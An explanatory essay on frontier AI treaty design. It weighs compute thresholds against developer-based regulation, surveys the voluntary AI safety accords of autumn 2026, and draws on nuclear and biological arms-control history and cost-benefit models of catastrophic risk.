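# Treaty design for frontier AI: how many developers must be bound, and whether to regulate compute or developers

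## What a frontier AI treaty would bind

A frontier AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit or supervise the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. None existed in early December 2026, though researchers and campaigners had drafted several, and governments and companies had signed a series of voluntary texts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) counts the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the technology, but that convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit which AI systems anyone may train.

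Anyone drafting a frontier AI treaty has to decide how many developers it must bind, and whether it should regulate computing power or the organisations that use it. Both decisions depend on how developers make these systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which determine how a program turns an input into an output. The developer starts with random values and runs text, code and images through the model. After each batch, chips calculate how to change every parameter to make the model's predictions slightly better. The developer then trains the model more narrowly, using scores that people or automated graders give to its answers and its success at tasks. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models in this way at or near the highest capability of the day.

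Building frontier AI takes chips, data, algorithms and researchers. Algorithms can be emailed, data can be copied at almost no cost, and researchers can change employers. Advanced chips are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, which is why so many treaty proposals start with them. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power ("compute") as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

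Two measures of compute come up constantly. FLOP counts floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform, and the total for a training run gives the size of the run. H100-equivalents measure a stock of chips: they express a fleet's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, that would match it. FLOP is to H100-equivalents roughly as kilometres driven are to horsepower. (H100-equivalents are cruder than they look, since the conversion usually compares arithmetic speed and ignores memory and the links between chips.)

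An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip roughly 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. The chips have to exchange results continually while they train, so developers usually put them in one site or a few closely linked ones, with a power supply large enough to run them.

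Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one), so training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second of one H100's peak output. Memory is the tighter limit. At one byte each, the parameters fill 400 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so a single server with eight chips can run the model.

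That calculation is for running one copy of the model. A company serving hundreds of millions of users needs a very large number of servers, and so does anyone who wants thousands of copies working in parallel. But a limit on training does not restrict a model that already exists. Anyone who steals the parameters, or gets them because the developer published them (an open-weight model), needs only the server to run a copy. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about whether a compute limit should count only the initial training or also later training and the compute used to run the model.

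### Four choices that are easy to confuse

A frontier AI treaty would create duties for the states that accept it. Each state would then have to turn those duties into national law, with a regulator and penalties, and that law would bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with penal legislation. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. A gap of eighteen months would be awkward for frontier AI, where a new generation of models can arrive sooner.

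The number of states that sign a treaty does not determine how many developers it binds. A treaty between only the United States and China could reach every developer under either country's law, while a treaty among 150 other states would leave the best-known developers unbound. The reach also depends on whether national law follows territory, nationality or the ownership of chips. When a Chinese company rents processors in a third country, it is not obvious which country should inspect it. The US Commerce Department addressed such rentals on 16 November, when it tightened chip restrictions to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

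A treaty also needs a regulated unit, the thing its limits and duties apply to. This can be a training run, a cluster of chips or a company. Each unit needs a trigger, a test for whether the rules apply to it. The trigger might be 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, or yearly research spending for a company. These two triggers can cover different organisations. A rich laboratory that trains many mid-sized models could stay under every compute threshold, while a small firm with a modest budget would cross the threshold if it rented chips for one very large run.

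The last choice is what the rule requires, which could be a report to a regulator, safety duties such as outside testing, a cap on size, or a halt. The choice of unit doesn't determine the requirement. A state can use a compute threshold only to decide who must file a report, though people often assume that a "compute treaty" means a cap. The same unit can also be used for several rules. In a draft by Tolga Bilge that Scholefield and colleagues review, only a joint international laboratory may develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The proposals also disagree about where regulation should begin. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put it at 10²¹ FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times higher, so two people who both favour a compute treaty may disagree widely about how much of the industry it should cover.

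### What governments and companies had signed

The most prominent American text is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review lists its four layers: internal controls on models in training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of reports. In the terms above, its only state party is the United States, its unit is the company, and its content is safety duties without a cap.

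It also has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, and doesn't require the audits to be published. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, examines the wording. Its author's team negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and no one can show that a signatory has breached a statement of belief. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to establish standards.

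The accord now has checkable dates, which September's text lacked. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. A company that misses a date still faces no legal penalty.

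On 21 September, eight days before the accord, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That trigger is based on what a model can do, whereas most draft treaties use the amount of compute that went into it.

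Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call at launch, representing twenty states and the European Commission (two were from Finland). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, 2026). For a treaty on frontier developers, the absence of the United States and China matters more than the support of the twenty states. The Call also neither specifies the thresholds nor creates the institution.

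France issued its own text on 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also undertook to publish what they know of their systems' capabilities and risks, open those systems to qualified independent experts and build in means of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, covered in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron put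 the text's support at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. Such a rule could help enforce the text, and could apply even to developers whose home states had not joined any agreement.

At the end of the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, under independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit's organisers wanted common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules.

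Washington and Beijing have kept their AI talks bilateral. At a summit in September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said, in remarks carried by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the agreement includes a direct line on which either side can warn the other of a serious AI incident, and an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military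 SI*. It also concerns military use of AI, which a treaty on frontier development might not cover.

### Whether to have a treaty at all

In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Bilge's absolute ceiling would put a halt into a treaty, as would a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, which would halt development by limiting compute. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty. Development above a compute threshold could continue only with audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk looked unacceptable.

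Even with the same thresholds, how much a conditional treaty differs from a halt depends heavily on whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply affirmative evidence that a model is safe, ideally including an account of how it reaches its conclusions, and they concede that nobody can currently give such an account. The UK's AI Security Institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Under those conditions, a conditional treaty that puts a strict burden of proof on developers becomes a halt in practice. Luca Righetti, whose argument the same review summarises, assumes that regulators will have to prove danger, so he wants researchers to design tests whose results would persuade a sceptical policymaker to intervene. A treaty that puts the burden on regulators would allow any model whose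 dangers the tests miss.

A more modest position, roughly the one Bessent has described, is that rivals should only warn each other. This needs no inspectors or agreed definition of a frontier model, and neither side gives up any lead. But it starts to work only after something has gone wrong, and it relies on the side with the accident to notice and disclose it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that verification could allow more cooperation, though they concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have already asked for more than warnings. Their open letter, covered in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), proposes an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities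 and keep a registry of serious incidents.

Opponents of slowing AI development mainly cite competition. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is an argument against binding only American developers, but it is much weaker against a treaty that also binds Chinese developers, unless one thinks China would cheat undetected. It also does not address accidents with American models. The heads of Nvidia and Meta also want to press ahead, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

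Several researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues favour international rules but think that rivalry between the great powers and slow ratification put a treaty out of reach for now. They would build instead on codes of conduct, standards and existing bodies. Their view gets some support from the autumn of 2026, when voluntary, non-binding texts appeared within weeks of one another. A framework convention is one possible compromise. States would first accept loosely worded duties and a standing conference, then negotiate the hard limits as protocols.

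Trump's position is less clear than his speeches suggest. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". But after the same summit he told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He did not say what these regulations would apply to.

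## What nuclear and biological arms control cost, and what they achieved

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear and biological weapons since the mid-twentieth century, so the designers of a frontier AI treaty would have a long record to learn from. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, provides the usual standard for judging that record. It describes arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, with three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it happens, and to lower the cost of preparing for it.

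These aims don't require anyone to own fewer weapons, and they can conflict. If a state moves its warheads from airfields onto submarines, a rival can no longer hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack, so war becomes less likely. But submarines are expensive, and a war would be just as destructive as before. A claim that a treaty "worked" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which aim the treaty achieved.

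Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, gives a different list of aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of these together, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Schelling and Halperin leave out advantage, but negotiators plainly care about it. In the Cold War, for example, the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

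### Why agreements are rare

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and treaties constrained very little of it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as a puzzle, because two rivals could agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce, skip the race and keep the money. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why states refuse to dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

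Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections that can reveal cheating also reveal secrets a rival could use in a war or an arms race. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A treaty must give inspectors enough access to catch cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

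Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of getting a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. A deal spares both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and S is the value of that saving. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating, and δ is the weight that both sides put on the next period. The arming state will keep its word if

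δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the saving the state would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered (either the weapon works and everybody finds out, or it fails and the watcher notices the cheating). The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that what the two states dispute is worth 1 a year and next year counts for 90% of this year, so the whole future is worth 10. Without a deal, a conflict leaves the watching state with 6.5 and the arming state with 2.5, and destroys 1. A year of secret arming uses up 0.1, has a one-in-ten chance of success, and would raise the arming state's 2.5 to 8. The right side is then about 0.4, and the deal holds if the watching state has at least a 38% chance of noticing a failed attempt each year.

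If spies and satellites provide a 38% chance of detecting arming, the two states need no inspectors. If they can't, the state that could arm has to admit inspectors, which improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict as well as its ability to detect arming. In the example, inspections can raise what the watcher could get by attacking from 6.5 to about 7 without preventing an agreement. Above that, the watcher's payoff from attacking and the other state's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming add up to more than 10, so no peaceful division satisfies both.

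In the model, if inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always available, however tempting it is to cheat, because perfect monitoring leaves the watching state no worse off than it would be without a treaty. The obstacle is therefore the information that inspections leak, and distrust alone doesn't prevent a deal. This strong claim comes from a model in which both states know each other's payoffs and neither has a parliament or an arms industry. In a 2026 book, discussed in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman considers domestic politics and argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can sometimes make agreement possible.

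The historical evidence is good, though Coe and Vaynman picked the cases themselves. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

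Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have policed that, as Allied supervisors had done in Germany after 1919, but the British government didn't want them to reveal how poorly Britain had armed itself, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while competition in other arms continued.

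The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit the capabilities they consider critical, and complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance". If that is right, better monitoring will achieve little. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state always punishes the cheating it detects, and without that threat the left side of the inequality falls to zero.

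### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest standing inspection system. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", the accounts, seals, cameras and visits the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023, the agency spent 14,302 days in the field, verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

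Nuclear safeguards cost little. In recent years they have taken roughly €150 million a year from the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget, excluding voluntary contributions. That is about the price of two modern fighter aircraft, or a little over €100,000 per facility. Member states are still slow to pay. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions to the whole agency at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had billed for 2025.

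The money buys much more assurance about some states than others. For 75 of the 190 states, the agency could conclude in 2024 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, meaning that it had found no sign of a hidden programme. These states have accepted an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For another 61 states with such a protocol, and 31 without one, the agency could conclude only that the material the state had declared remained in peaceful use. It reached no conclusion on 15 states, whose agreements follow an outdated text for countries with little or no nuclear material. In the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, safeguards cover only selected civilian facilities and do not limit the arsenals.

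President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because alliances, expense and American pressure also discouraged governments. Safeguards also can't keep a state in the treaty if it wants to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

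Iran is the hardest current case. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium in 2025 and drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities. The agency stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the war. By June it had made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, its director general told the agency's board (IAEA, 2026). The United States and Israel had by then fought Iran for three months with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) reports that the agency's assessment of the programme had barely changed.

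The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran already showed this trade-off. It provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman suggest that inspecting those bases would have given the United States targeting information. The omission was a loophole, as critics said, but a deal that included those inspections might have been impossible. The attacks of 2026 make it easier to see why Iran would have refused them.

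### The test ban and the missile treaties

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

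The two sides never closed the gap of four visits a year. This was not the only obstacle to a full test ban, since they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, the only kind that required inspectors. It sharply reduced radioactive fallout but saved hardly any money, because both countries kept testing underground. Negotiators finished a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

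The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a better outcome because negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These were harder for satellites to count than missiles in fixed silos, because they were smaller and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials then realised that the same rules would let Soviet inspectors see American stealth technology and radar, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal.

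In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, Washington asked for narrower access, to a single missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. The two governments signed once both thought that inspections would do them little harm.

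By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued until 2001. Each side could make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years (20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five), and could keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory. The missiles accounted for only a few per cent of the two arsenals, and the treaty allowed both sides to keep the nuclear warheads. Its main benefit was to make war less likely, since some of these missiles could have hit targets within about ten minutes of launch, leaving leaders almost no time to find out whether a warning was false.

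Both sides of the argument about inspections can cite how the treaty ended. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not leave the treaty until 2019, the kind of delay the National Institute for Public Policy complains about. But by the American account, the illegal tests began no earlier than 2008, seven years after inspections ended.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The Biden administration extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons the treaty didn't cover. Inspections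 had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

New START permitted only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026 and left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit. The two countries can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, but they can't see how many warheads are on each missile, which inspectors used to check. A planner who doesn't know the number will tend to assume it is high and ask for more weapons. A future agreement might have to settle for limiting what satellites can count. SALT I is a precedent. Those talks succeeded in 1972, whereas a similar proposal to freeze strategic weapons failed in 1964, and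 Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon, which none of these other treaties does, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

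The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) dates the post-war phase of the Soviet programme from 1945 to 1992, so it continued for 17 years after the convention took effect in 1975. Soviet scientists developed agents that were more virulent, more resistant to treatment and harder to diagnose. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

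It is hard to say how much the convention achieved. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's list of documented state weapons programmes, Britain had closed its programme by 1957, Canada and the United States by 1969 and France by 1972, all before the convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa ran programmes after that. Judging by these dates, the convention mostly confirmed decisions that governments had already made and failed to stop those that wanted to continue. It may also have discouraged other governments from starting programmes, but a list of programmes cannot show whether it did.

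Parties began negotiating a verification protocol with declarations and visits in 1995 and had a long draft by 2001. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. These objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between too little transparency to detect cheating and so much that it exposes secrets. Ordinary politics, including a dispute over export controls, also contributed to the protocol's failure, according to the article in War on the Rocks.

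In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention's permanent support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention had a budget of around $77 million and more than 450 posts. In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to add a fourth person to the unit and set up a working group to look again at compliance and verification. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise by the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The convention still has no standing verification system.

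### One estimate of what prevention is worth

Whether a few million dollars a year is too little depends on how much risk the money could remove. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made one of the few published attempts to calculate this for biological threats. They calculate the cost of saving one year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of a protective measure over a century, N is the number of attacks or outbreaks they expect in that century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

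For C, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there. They base this on a World Bank figure of $1.9–3.4 billion a year for the first five years. The World Bank thought such spending would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume it would also reduce deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20%. For an outbreak that could kill everyone, they assume a reduction of only 1%, because the pathogen would probably be designed to defeat medical defences.

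N is harder to estimate for human extinction because there are no past cases to count, so the paper uses three methods. The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The second starts from a published estimate that laboratory accidents in the United States have a 0.002–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. It then doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, multiplies by four to cover the rest of the world, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extends the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than five billion people.

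For extinction, L includes the life-years of everyone who would otherwise have lived. A population of ten billion lasting 1.6 million years, about the lifespan of a typical mammal species, gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, rounded down to 10¹⁶. For smaller events, each death counts as 50 life-years.

| Type of event | Expected number in a century | Loss per event | Share of risk removed | Cost per life-year |
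|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small incident | 100 | 1–10 lives | 20% | $25m–$250m |
| Larger attack | 10 | 100–1,000 lives | 20% | $2.5m–$25m |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 lives | 20% | $250,000–$2.5m |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, from laboratory risks | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, from past wars and attacks | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

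Even the highest cost estimate for extinction, $1,600 per life-year, is less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate for ordinary disasters. Most of this difference comes from counting future generations. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the survey method still gives $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, within the limit of about $100,000 that rich countries consider reasonable in health care. The laboratory method gives $330,000 to $16 million, which exceeds that limit and overlaps with the range for ordinary disasters.

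Readers can decide for themselves how much future people should count. The weakest assumption is that better hospitals and vaccines would remove 1% of the risk, a factual claim with no supporting data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it conservative. But if someone has designed a pathogen to get past hospitals and vaccines, improving them might remove a thousandth of a per cent of the risk, or none. At a thousandth of a per cent, the laboratory method's cost estimate rises from $1,600 to $1.6 million, and the advantage over preventing ordinary disasters could disappear.

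The $250 billion also pays for health care and not for arms control. Still, the same arithmetic gives a target that a verification body would have to meet. If the Biological Weapons Convention had an organisation as expensive as the chemical one, it would cost $7.7 billion over a century, about 3% of $250 billion. It would match the health programme's value against extinction if it removed 0.03% of the risk. That sounds easy, and perhaps it is, but nobody has measured how much risk inspections of this kind would remove. (Whether a similar sum favours a treaty on AI depends on quantities that are at least as uncertain.)

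### Few large sites, many small ones

Nuclear arms control has a much better record than biological arms control, and much of the difference is physical. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this within the nuclear field by comparing a ban on making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are few in number, large, slow to work and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, needs little space and can look like ordinary explosives testing. To rule it out, inspectors would have to visit many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

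Biology has the second problem nearly everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study what happens to arms control when the same technology has civilian and military uses, and the article in War on the Rocks borrows their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays where it is and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. (The chip cluster behind a frontier AI model is as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, but its uses are as mixed as a fermenter's.)

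A technology with civilian uses can still be inspected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. The chemical industry has thousands of plants and many trade secrets, yet international inspectors visit some of the plants every year under the convention. This is probably possible in large part because a chemical arsenal that would matter in a war takes tonnes of material, so inspectors can look for missing stocks and suspicious equipment. By contrast, a state can destroy its stock of a pathogen before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a single vial after they leave.

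## Is binding AI developers worth its cost?

A frontier AI treaty would lower the chance of a catastrophe by some amount, and it would cost something even if it failed. Let N be its net value to a state that is considering whether to join:

N = q(d·L − F − V − S) − A

Here q is the chance that states adopt the treaty and comply with it, d is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe if they do, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. F is the benefit the state forgoes because developers build less or build later, V is the cost of verification, and S is the loss from secrets that verification exposes. F, V and S are inside the bracket because the state incurs them only if the treaty takes effect. A is the cost of negotiating, which governments incur even if talks fail.

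Setting N to zero, dividing by q and solving for d gives the break-even value:

d* = (F + V + S + A/q)/L

A treaty is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than a break-even amount, d*. Nobody knows the actual reduction, d, but it is easier to judge whether d exceeds a threshold than to estimate it.

The numbers below are for the United States alone, because most of the published figures are American and a government decides mainly on what a treaty does for its own people. They cover ten years, without discounting. The two cases are a duty to report large training runs and a halt to frontier training that leaves existing models in use.

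### The value of the loss averted

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. For 340 million people that makes L $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of GDP, and one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion. (The agencies' value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, so applying it to everyone's death is a stretch.)

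In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the same value to estimate how much a society should spend on AI safety. His baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across ten million simulations with the risk drawn from between 0 and 2%, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year, in 65% of runs. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

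The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. In the model, that spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, so it values a life ten times too highly.

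Jones's solution depends only on the product of risk and the value of life, so if the value of life is a tenth as large, his answers hold for risks ten times as large. The best spending is then 15.8% for a 10% chance of extinction, 8.3% for a 5% chance, and zero for a 1% chance. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion therefore still holds for someone who trusts that survey, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

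Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% risk. Much of that willingness probably comes from their baseline assumption that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future that would be lost far richer than the present.

### The benefits forgone

Developers' revenue is a poor guide to F. It understates the benefit, because customers buy a product only if it is worth at least its price to them. It also measures only today's models, which would stay in use under the halt. Investment is a better guide to what people expect from future models. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The Manhattan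 Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*

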